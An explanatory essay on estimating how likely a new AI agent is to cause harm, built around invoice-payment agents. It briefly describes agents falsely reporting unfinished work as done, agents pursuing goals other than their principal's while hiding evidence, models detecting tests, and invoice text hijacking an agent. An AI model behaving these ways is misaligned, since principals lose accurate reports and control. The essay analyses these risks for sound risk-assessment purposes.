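# Inside-View and Outside-View Estimates of the Probability That a New AI Agent Causes Harm

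## What are the inside and outside views of an AI delegate's risk?

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as email, a code editor or a payment card. When a person or organisation authorises an agent to act for them, the agent is their delegate and they are its principal. Before giving an agent this authority, the principal needs some idea of how likely the agent is to cause harm. The principal can estimate this probability from how often harm occurred in a class of comparable past cases, which is the outside view, or from the details and causal workings of the particular system, which is the inside view.

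Invoice payment is a convenient example because firms have begun to delegate it. In October 2026, Visa and two billing companies, BILL and Billtrust, were piloting agents that start and complete business payments without human authentication (Smith, *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments*, Bloomberg). The buyer still approves the invoice. BILL's agent then enters the supplier's payment portal and pays by card, using a digital stand-in for the card details. The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments* describes controls that tie each payment to the approved instruction and to one invoice.

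An analyst taking the inside view would follow a payment through these steps, looking for places where it could go wrong. In an invented example, the agent misreads the amount on 1 invoice in 1,000, and the control that compares the amount with the approved instruction misses 1 in 100 of those misreadings. Multiplying the two rates gives one wrong payment in 100,000. An analyst taking the outside view would estimate the risk from records of how often payments made by earlier software or human clerks did harm, without examining the steps. If the records showed 4 harmful payments in 100,000, this estimate would be four times the first.

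The inside analysis may have left out a risk, such as a fraudster who sends a convincing false invoice that the buyer approves. Or the old payments may have been made without the new controls, which would make them a poor guide. The principal can't tell from the two numbers alone which explanation is right.

BILL flagged about $1.5 billion of customer payments in fiscal 2026 that resulted from simple mistakes or unusual activity, according to The Paypers' *BILL launches agentic AI tools for SMB finance teams*. An outside view starts from records like this, but the figure is a sum of money, and a base rate requires the number of bad payments and the total number of payments. An unusual payment also isn't necessarily harmful.

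### The curriculum project

The distinction comes from the psychology of planning. In a 1977 technical report, *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky separated singular information about the case itself, such as a new novel's author, style and plot, from distributional information about how similar cases turned out, such as how well novels of that type sell. They argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable. They called one result the "planning fallacy", the habit of underestimating how long a project will take, which persists even in people with long experience of missing their own deadlines.

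Part of their explanation is that intuition is a poor guide to the combined probability of many small risks. A building goes up on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each disruption is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. A forecaster who takes what they called the "external approach" asks how long such projects usually last, without trying to list the ways a plan might fail.

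Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, used "inside view" to mean the habit of anchoring a forecast on plans and scenarios, and illustrated it with one of Kahneman's own projects (the passage is reprinted in the post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*). In 1976 Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision making. About a year in, each member wrote down how many months the team would need to complete a draft, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall how other teams that had started from nothing had fared from the same stage. The expert answered that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He added that the present team was, if anything, slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished some eight years later.

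The teams the expert could recall were his reference class, the set of past cases one compares with the new case. The 40% is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome within that class.

In a later account, *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman added that the expert's own estimate had fallen inside the optimistic range. The expert knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with the forecast until somebody asked. Kahneman rightly called the accuracy of the outside forecast "surely a fluke", since it rested on one man's memory of some other teams, and one accurate forecast proves little. The record of base rates in large projects is far better evidence for the outside view. Kahneman argued more generally that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and may show that the inside forecast is far off.

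Kahneman and Tversky proposed that forecasters start from the average of the class and use what they know about the case to adjust it, moving towards their intuitive estimate only as far as the predictive accuracy of such estimates justifies. Say a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its kind average 4,000, and the correlation between such predictions and actual sales is about 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. With a correlation of zero, it would be the class average of 4,000. They offered this method as a suggestion that nobody had yet evaluated systematically. It also requires choosing a class, and people can disagree about which one to use (the same author's books, or all hardback novels?), especially for a new kind of AI agent.

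Both terms have since taken on other meanings. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* describes some of them, such as the contrast between a person's own reasoning and a judgement that also takes account of other people's, and cites Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 post "Taboo 'Outside View'". In the original sense, a survey of expert opinion is an outside view only if the experts are counting past cases.

An estimate from either view should be calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the events that a forecaster gives a 10% chance should occur. People are often poorly calibrated. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when experimenters asked people for ranges that would contain the true value 98% of the time, the true value typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature did much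 better, which Kahneman and Tversky attributed to the repetitive work and the feedback after each forecast.

### Harm modes and expected cost

A delegate can do damage in many ways, called harm modes, each with its own probability and severity. The 23 categories of failure in *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), drawn from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, can serve as a first list. They include overstepping the authority granted, falsely claiming to have completed an action, and using time and computing power without making progress.

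To get from a list to a single figure, multiply each mode's probability by its damage and add up the results:

Expected cost = Σ P(harm mode) × Damage(harm mode)

The website Delegation Risk Framework applies methods from finance and nuclear safety to AI agents. Its page *Core Concepts* works through a human example, an employee who is allowed to write cheques.

| Harm mode | Probability | Damage | Contribution |
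|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | 0.01 | $1,000 | $10 |
| Unauthorised payment | 0.001 | $50,000 | $50 |
| Fraud | 0.0001 | $500,000 | $50 |
| Total | | | $110 |

The $110 is a long-run average, and no single period will show a loss of that size. If the three modes are independent, nothing goes wrong in about 99 periods out of 100. Fraud accounts for $50 of the total, nearly half, at an estimated probability of 1 in 10,000. Employers have less experience with this probability than with the other two, and if it were actually ten times higher, the total would be $560.

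The damage column needs as much care as the probabilities, because damage depends heavily on whether the principal can undo the action. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list a financial trade, a deleted database and an email to an outsider among the acts that cannot be reversed, and call for stricter limits on authority over such acts. Adding the modes together also hides how severe each one is. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that this formula can make an extremely severe but very improbable harm look minimal. They read the European Union's AI Act as putting severity first, since it forbids some practices regardless of how probable the harm is. A principal who could not survive the $500,000 fraud has a similar reason to look at the rows as well as the total.

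A principal deciding whether to delegate must weigh the expected harm against what the agent would gain for them. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) prove that a principal can rationally hand an agent every kind of decision only if they regard its values as almost perfectly aligned with their own. Handing over one kind of task can be rational even if the agent is considerably misaligned, provided it judges facts better than the principal or has better options available. The question "How dangerous is this agent?" therefore has no single answer, and an estimate of harm should name the task, for example by estimating how often the agent will overpay an invoice under a given set of controls.

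### Events and units of exposure

The cheque table does not give the period or number of cheques its probabilities cover. *Glossary*, on the same website, measures the total in dollars per time period. The expected loss from the employee is $110 a year if the probabilities are yearly and $1,320 a year if they are monthly. If they apply to each cheque and the employee writes twenty a week, it is more than $114,000 a year.

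A probability is meaningful only if it specifies the event and the unit of exposure, such as one action, one task or one year of use. Gasiola and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecast of a 40% chance of rain. It may mean that rain fell at some point on 40% of similar days, or that there is a 40% chance of rain at any given moment, in which case some rain during the day is close to certain. For AI systems, they contrast the event "interaction *i* causes harm", which is usually improbable, with "some interaction causes harm during the year", which may be very probable for the same system. They worry that companies will choose whichever reading puts their product in a lower risk class, and recommend asking for estimates under several readings.

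A risk that looks negligible per task can be large over a year. If each task causes harm with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harm in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the invoice agent handles 200 tasks a day, it handles 73,000 in a year. At 1 in 100,000 per task, the chance of at least one harm in that year is 1 − 0.99999⁷³⁰⁰⁰, or about 52%. At the outside estimate of 4 in 100,000, it is about 95%.

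Expected cost depends on the average number of harms, 73,000 × 0.00001 = 0.73 a year, since a second harm costs money too. Coupa, whose agent assembles batches of payments, counted 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in the agent's first five weeks, or about $8,400 each, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*. A person or a separate system has to release these payments before any money moves. If every harmful payment lost the full $8,400, the expected cost would be about $6,100 a year.

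Independence is a strong assumption for software, because one bug may affect every invoice in a batch. If harms always came in groups of ten, with the same average number per task, the chance of any harm in the year would fall from 52% to about 7%, and each incident would be ten times as large. The expected cost would stay the same, but a principal would notice the difference, because most years would pass without incident and a year with one would be much worse.

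The conclusions we can draw from a count of complaints also depend on the unit. Mittal and colleagues identified 4,367 posts that described at least one failure, or 2.7% of the Reddit posts they collected. We can infer little from this rate per post about the rate per task, since people tend to post about frustrating or unusual experiences. A follow-up study with 73 experienced users confirmed that Reddit reports are not a reliable guide to how common each failure is.

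### Accidents, wrong goals and catastrophes

Harm modes also differ in their causes, which affects the evidence that a principal can hope to collect. *Risk Decomposition*, another page of the Delegation Risk Framework, divides them into accidents and goal-directed misbehaviour, which it calls defection. In an accident, the system fails to do what its principal wanted, for example by misreading an amount or inventing a reference. In a defection, the system is in effect working towards something other than the principal's interests.

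The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways goal-directed misbehaviour can arise without malice. First, developers or users may give a model a goal that only imperfectly matches what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers more correct. Second, the model may draw the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

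Accidents leave traces in logs and tests, so a principal can estimate their frequency by counting. A system that defects, meaning it pursues a goal other than the principal's, may hide the evidence. To detect defection, *Risk Decomposition* recommends red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour) and interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings). It also predicts that accidents will become rarer as systems improve, while defection may become more common. A base rate from older agents could then overstate the risk of accidents and understate the risk of defection. The page attributes roughly 60% of the risk from agentic systems to accidents, but it labels the figure highly uncertain and offers no data for it.

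In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned or acted for longer. The researchers infer that failures on long, hard tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their frontier models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, date from 2025, and their definition of bias includes plain ignorance, such as choosing the same wrong answer to a science question every time. The distinction is still useful for planning tests. Repeated runs will reveal an erratic failure at roughly its true rate if the test tasks resemble the real ones. A consistent failure may appear every time or never, depending on whether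 the tests include the situation that triggers it, so repeated runs with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed what the agent had learned.

Whether harm comes from an accident or a wrong goal does not determine how severe it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) devotes a section to accidental catastrophe, in which "accidental" means only that nobody intended the harm; the system may have carried out its assigned task very effectively. An agent that reports unfinished work as done because its training rewarded the appearance of success is pursuing a wrong goal, but the damage may be only one wasted afternoon.

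Everyday losses are frequent enough to count if someone notices them, but the users Mittal and colleagues studied rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. There are few or no catastrophes to count. Gasiola and colleagues describe how this lack of data affects the estimate. A frequentist, who equates probability with observed frequency, may assign zero to a harm that has not yet appeared in the data. A Bayesian, who starts with a prior probability and revises it as evidence arrives, gets a figure above zero, but with no cases on record its size depends heavily on the prior.

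## Why is it hard to tell whether an estimate of harm is calibrated?

Calibration is hard to check when the harm has never occurred, which is usual for a serious harm by a new agent. But a record without harm limits how high the risk can plausibly be.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has made *n* payments without harm, and each payment had the same chance *p* of doing harm, independently of the rest. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. We can therefore reject any value of *p* so high that a clean record would have been surprising. Statisticians usually set the threshold at 5%, so the highest rate we can't reject satisfies

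(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without an event. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it for doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming complication rates of zero.

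To support the claim that fewer than 1 payment in 40,000 does harm, a principal needs 120,000 clean payments, or 600 days of work for an invoice agent that handles 200 a day. A claim of 1 in 10 million needs 30 million clean payments, which would take about 411 years. If one payment is harmful, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the claim of 1 in 40,000 then requires about 190,000 payments. An agent that does harm once in 120,000 payments, a third of the claimed rate, still has only a 37% chance of completing 120,000 payments without harm. Coupa's agent assembled 2,395 payments in its first five weeks, and even if all of them were harmless, the bound is only about 1 in 800.

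The rule of three gives a worst case, and the most likely rate is lower. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate after *n* cases without an event. In one of their examples, a hospital changed its sepsis care and then saw no preventable deaths among 50 patients, against a national figure of 1 in 100. The rule of three allows a rate of up to 6%, while their formula gives 0.8%. They take the 0.8% as a sign that the change reduced the risk, but that conclusion is too strong, because even at a rate of 1 in 100 there would be no preventable deaths among 50 patients about 61% of the time.

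A decision can depend heavily on where the true rate lies between zero and the upper bound. *The First Positive* considers a medical test with no false positives in 13,000 trials. If the false-positive rate is at its upper bound of 3/13,000, a positive result is right only 1.7% of the time because the condition is so rare, but if the rate is zero, a positive result is always right.

A Bayesian can replace the range with a single figure, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting recommendations. After 120,000 clean payments, for example, two standard priors, the uniform and the Jeffreys, give average rates of about 1 in 120,000 and 1 in 240,000. It also warns that using upper bounds out of caution can distort later calculations. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks without harm of any kind,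 so the upper bound on its total rate of harm is 0.3%. An analyst who applies that bound separately to each of 23 harm modes and adds the results will get a total of 6.9%.

### Testing for very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, and developers of driverless cars later faced it with test mileage. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

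Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. An observer who starts with no opinion and watches a system run for *t* hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours. Justifying even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore requires first watching for a billion hours. Strong prior beliefs could shorten the wait, but the conclusion would then rest mostly on those beliefs. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, an observer must essentially have believed it before the test.

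Tracking the failure rate as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolating, does not avoid the need for long testing. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Programmers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each further improvement takes longer. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini studied, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

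Users of AI may be more tempted by redundancy, because they can easily have one model check another. If three programs vote on each answer and each fails independently on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested whether failures are independent by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about AI agents in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Agents may share training histories, so their agreement may reflect a shared error.

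A developer's record is weak evidence too. If all *n* of its earlier systems met a safety target, and we started with no opinion about its methods, the next system has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of meeting the target. After ten successes out of ten, that probability is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can still quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli's calculations show that test time depends heavily on the system. Their aircraft software handles about ten inputs a second, and testers can't run it faster than real time. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall from over a million years to 16 days. An invoice agent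 is more like this slow system, because its developer can run it on many invoices in parallel. To support an estimate of 1 harmful payment in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 clean tests, which is feasible.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and accepted that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing possible. But the value of that testing is limited by whether engineers can trust the test set-up and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output was correct. If the oracle cannot detect a type of harm, even 30 million tests will provide no information about it.

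Another response is to require less of the software. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms must provide the rest of the required safety. A payment limit that the agent can't change plays a similar role for the principal. It takes only 30,000 trials without a failure to support a figure of 1 in 10,000.

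### Scoring forecasters

We can check a forecaster by looking at many of their forecasts together, instead of testing one agent many times. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 agents a 1% chance of causing harm within a year, and the true rate is 3%. We should expect three harms, but three or more would occur about 8% of the time even if 1% were correct. We need at least four to reject the forecast at the 5% level, and the chance of seeing that many with 100 agents is only 35%. With 300 agents, the chance of rejecting it is about 80%.

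Suppose one forecaster gives each new agent a 1% chance of causing harm, and another correctly says 3%. A year without harm can't show that the first forecast is too low, because a lower forecast fits a harmless year better. It can count against the correct forecast once there have been about 100 agents, since at a 3% rate the chance that none of them causes harm is only 5%. It would take about 300 agents without harm to count as strongly against the 1% forecast. If the forecasts were a hundred times smaller, the number of agents needed would be about a hundred times larger.

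Scoring rules assign a number to each forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is (*f* − *y*)², where *f* is the forecast probability of harm and *y* is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, measured in units called nats, is −ln *f* if harm occurs and −ln(1 − *f*) if it doesn't. Lower is better for both. Both are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe.

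The table compares a correct forecast of 1% with one that is ten times too low.

| | Brier, forecast 1% | Brier, forecast 0.1% | Log, forecast 1% | Log, forecast 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs | 0.9801 | 0.9980 | 4.605 | 6.908 |
| No harm | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Expected, if the true rate is 1% | 0.00990 | 0.00998 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Understating the risk tenfold adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, an increase of less than 1%, because the increase depends on the difference between the true and forecast probabilities, which is less than one percentage point. The same error adds 0.014 nats to the expected log score, an increase of about a quarter. A principal who calculates expected cost from the lower forecast will understate it tenfold, so the log score is the better guide for rare harms. However, a single harm can dominate a forecaster's whole log-score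 record, and a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the harm occurs.

Neither scoring rule makes up for a shortage of cases. If the true rate of harm is 1%, there is a 37% chance that no harm occurs in 100 cases, and a forecaster who said 0.1% would then score better under both rules than one who correctly said 1%.

A calibrated forecaster may also be of little use. Lin and colleagues note that someone who always states the average rate is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a principal which agents are more dangerous. Scoring individual steps would supply more data than scoring whole tasks, but they show that calibrated estimates for each step don't guarantee a calibrated estimate for the task. In their example, a task has two steps, and both succeed if the same coin lands heads. Each step has a 50% chance of success, so multiplying gives 25%, but the task succeeds half the time.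 If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the task never succeeds. In their experiments with agents, combining all of a task's checkpoints into one score could hide overconfidence that appeared only late in long runs.

### When trials are not independent and identical

The calculations so far assume that every trial has the same probability of harm and that no trial affects another. Neither assumption holds for AI agents, and this usually makes a harm-free record weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

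When a developer updates the model, the existing record describes the earlier version. If an update arrives every month, the invoice agent makes about 6,000 payments per version, and a month without harm supports an upper bound of only 1 in 2,000 on the probability of harm per payment. Records from earlier versions are still relevant if little has changed, but how much weight to give them is a matter of judgement. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two ordinary software products are. They also warned that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it might make the system.

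Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so their harms can cluster. If harms come in groups of ten, as in the earlier example, 120,000 clean payments amount to only 12,000 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 4,000. An inside estimate can also be wrong if the agent and its control share a weakness. In the invoice example, the control misses 1 in 100 of the agent's misreadings, but the analyst might have measured this rate on errors planted at random. If the control misses half of the agent's real errors because blurred scans mislead both, the rate of wrong payments would be 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

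A fraudster can choose invoices deliberately, trying one wording after another and reusing whatever works on every copy of the model. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. The rate of harm then depends on how many attempts the fraudster can make, and a long record of honest invoices is little help in estimating it.

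Harms that nobody notices make a record look clean when it isn't. If people notice only a quarter of harmful payments, 120,000 apparently harmless ones support a bound of only 1 in 10,000. Medical researchers have the same problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who find a report of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Voluntary reports are a poor substitute for a deliberate search. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators advise drug companies against using such reports to calculate how common a side effect is. For effects discovered only after a drug is on sale, regulators prefer the rule of three, though the rule can make a side effect seem more common than it is.

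Precautions, by contrast, can make a good forecast look too high. If a principal hears that an agent has a 5% chance of causing a loss and requires a human to approve its payments, the loss may never happen, even if 5% was right for the agent without that step. Principals also turn down agents with high estimates, so the recorded outcomes come mainly from agents with low ones. Forecasters can reduce the problem by stating which precautions they assume, and principals can help by counting the bad payments that the approver stopped.

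New tools and permissions change the trials. A record of paying approved invoices doesn't cover an agent that can now add suppliers or change their bank details. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that software's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. Even a careful test may differ from real use in a way that matters, for instance if the model detects that it is being tested.

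### Predicting behaviour in a new setting

Even an unlimited record from the old setting may not be enough to predict what an agent will do in a new one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for agents that choose the action with the highest expected payoff according to an internal causal model of the world. They assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the old setting. An observer sees the circumstances, actions and results there, but not the model. Many models can fit the same record and still lead to different choices in the new setting, so the observer can rule out an action there only if some alternative beats it under all of them.

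Bellot and colleagues use the running example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In the old setting, 40% of patients fall into a certain blood-pressure group. In the new setting, a second drug puts everyone into that group. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that the AI could have, both of which exactly reproduce the data from the old setting. Under the first model, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients in the new setting and treatment 0 works for 20%. Under the second, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 works for 80%. The AI might therefore prefer either treatment in the new setting, and more data from the old setting would never show which one.

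The theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out an action when the new setting fixes some variable at a value *z*. If there are two actions, *a* and *b*, each either succeeds or fails, and the agent has no further information about the case, the smallest possible advantage of *a* over *b* is

P(*z* and success | *a*) + P(*z* and failure | *b*) − 1

with both probabilities taken from the old record. The observer can rule out *b* only if this is above zero. In the medical example it is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8 the other way round, so neither treatment can be excluded. Each probability in the formula can be no larger than the frequency of *z* itself. If the choice of action doesn't affect *z*, it follows that *z* must have held in more than half of the old cases. At 40%, no pattern of results could have settled the question.

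If the agent knows that something has changed but nobody can specify how, the observer can't rule out any action, whatever the record contains. Knowing how common each type of patient is in the new setting helps somewhat, but in the example, both treatments remain possible when the share in the blood-pressure group rises from 40% to 90% for unknown reasons. The bounds also loosen if the agent pursues a proxy for the intended goal, and if nothing links the proxy to the goal, the record doesn't help. There was this kind of ambiguity about the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place, because its behaviour in training fitted the proxy and the intended goal equally well.

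Bellot and colleagues also find that an observer can use an agent's behaviour to narrow down how much harm the agent expects its actions to cause. But behaviour can never establish whether the agent regards those actions as fair, in the sense that the result would have been the same for someone from a different group.

These are worst-case results, and an action that an observer can't rule out may still be very unlikely. But to give it a probability, the observer needs a prior over the possible internal models. When two models fit the old record equally well, the record doesn't change their relative odds, though other kinds of evidence can. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds tighten when the observer has records from several settings, or knows something about which variables affect which. For the invoice agent, that is a reason to use some of the tests on unfamiliar suppliers, currencies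 and permissions, even if that leaves fewer for ordinary invoices.

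## Which reference class does a new AI agent belong to?

A principal with no record for a new agent has to estimate its rate of harm from other cases, and the estimate depends on which cases they choose. They could compare an agent that pays invoices with its developer's earlier models, with other payment software or with clerks who do the same job, and each comparison draws on a different set of records.

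### The reference class problem

In 1876 the logician John Venn considered the probability that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to both the class of fifty-year-old Englishmen and the class of people with tuberculosis, which have different survival rates. Venn pointed out that anything has an indefinite number of attributes, and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named the difficulty of choosing among them the problem of the reference class.

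The choice of reference class can affect how long someone spends in prison. In December 1991, customs officers arrested Charles Shonubi at JFK Airport in New York for smuggling heroin. His sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, when he wasn't caught. As evidence, prosecutors offered the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between his first and last trips. Legal scholars have argued ever since about whether those smugglers were the right reference class, and if so, why.

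In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A principal could narrow the class from all business payments to payments by AI agents, then to payments by this model, then to this version's payments to one supplier. Each step makes the remaining cases more like the new one but leaves fewer of them. The current version may have made only a few dozen payments to that supplier, and even if none caused harm, that record would rule out only high rates of harm.

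The advice also doesn't help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose the agent has made 2 harmful payments in 100,000, with nearly all its payments going to domestic suppliers, while clerks paying overseas suppliers have made 20 in 100,000. The principal now wants the agent to pay overseas suppliers. The agent's true rate for overseas payments could lie between the two figures, or above both if it is especially bad at foreign invoices. Only records of the agent paying overseas suppliers would settle the question, and there are too few of those so far.

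Frequentists face the reference class problem because they have to count a frequency within some class. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that other accounts of probability face it as well. Someone who counts equally possible cases must decide which cases to count. Someone who treats probability as a physical tendency must specify the set-up that has the tendency, such as the agent alone or the agent with its payment limit. A Bayesian who asks only that beliefs be consistent escapes the problem, but in Hájek's view such a theory gives no guidance on what to believe. A Bayesian who wants beliefs to fit observed frequencies must choose which frequencies to use. Hájek concluded that probabilities are always relative to some condition. On this view, there is no single true probability to find, but the principal still has to decide which probability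 to act on.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, though no purely statistical tool can solve it for an individual case. For example, a platform that runs thousands of agents could collect the cases where two reference classes give different estimates and check which class's estimates were closer to the outcomes. A principal with one new agent can't do this before the agent starts work.

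### Candidate classes for a new agent

The models most similar to a new agent are usually the same developer's earlier ones. The developer has logs and test results for them, and a principal who used the last version has records of its work on the same kind of invoices under the same controls. Successive models also tend to share training methods, and probably some weaknesses. But they differ wherever the developer has changed something, and developers release new models to change how they perform.

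This class goes out of date quickly because agents' abilities are growing fast. The evaluator METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the agent completes in 50% of attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that pace horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so a record from a year ago describes agents that could complete tasks only about a tenth as long.

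The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the time horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress.

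Progress on everyday work may be slower than METR's chart implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks of two to four human hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data of this kind that real task horizons are shorter than the chart implies and are growing more slowly. Even so, a base rate of failure taken from March (77%) would have been 23 percentage points too high by October (54%). If OpenAI's researchers had meanwhile moved on to tasks of four to eight hours, the October failure rate would have been 65%. A principal who updates the reference class for a better model therefore also has to account for the harder work that people will give it.

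The kind of task mattered at least as much as the date. In one of OpenAI's breakdowns, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. When the reference class is narrow, matching the task may therefore matter more than matching the model version. All these figures measure success rather than harm, though, and an agent can fail at a task without harming anyone or do harm while completing it.

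One compromise is to keep old records but give them less weight. In the earlier example of an invoice agent with monthly updates, the current version's 6,000 clean payments support an upper bound of 1 in 2,000. If nothing has gone wrong for several years, and a payment loses half its weight for every 3.6 months of age, the whole history counts as about 34,000 payments, and the bound falls to about 1 in 11,000. But the 3.6-month figure is based on how fast capability grows, and the rate of harm may change at a very different speed.

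Other firms' agents are a second possible reference class, and the most natural one for a principal who has never used an agent. They may do the same job and even run on the same model, but their tools, permissions and controls differ. For example, Coupa's agent can't release its own payments, while BILL's agent pays the supplier itself. A wrong amount that Coupa's release step would catch could go straight through with BILL's agent.

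The data on other firms' agents are mostly published incidents, which the next section examines, and rarely include a count of the tasks that went well. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, had this problem when looking for past rates of serious AI incidents, and divided the number of incidents by the number of AI companies, of AI patents and of AI journal articles. A principal couldn't use any of these as a unit of exposure, because the number of incidents per patent, for example, doesn't give the risk per payment.

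Ordinary software has the longest record. Firms have run automated payment systems for decades, through the same bank connections and often with the same limits and approval steps. These systems are a good comparison for the ordinary software around the agent, such as the control that compares each amount with the approved instruction, but a poor one for the agent itself. Conventional code applies fixed rules that a developer can test, whereas a language model interprets whatever text it receives. For example, the agent may treat a supplier's note at the bottom of an invoice as an instruction, while the old system would treat it only as data.

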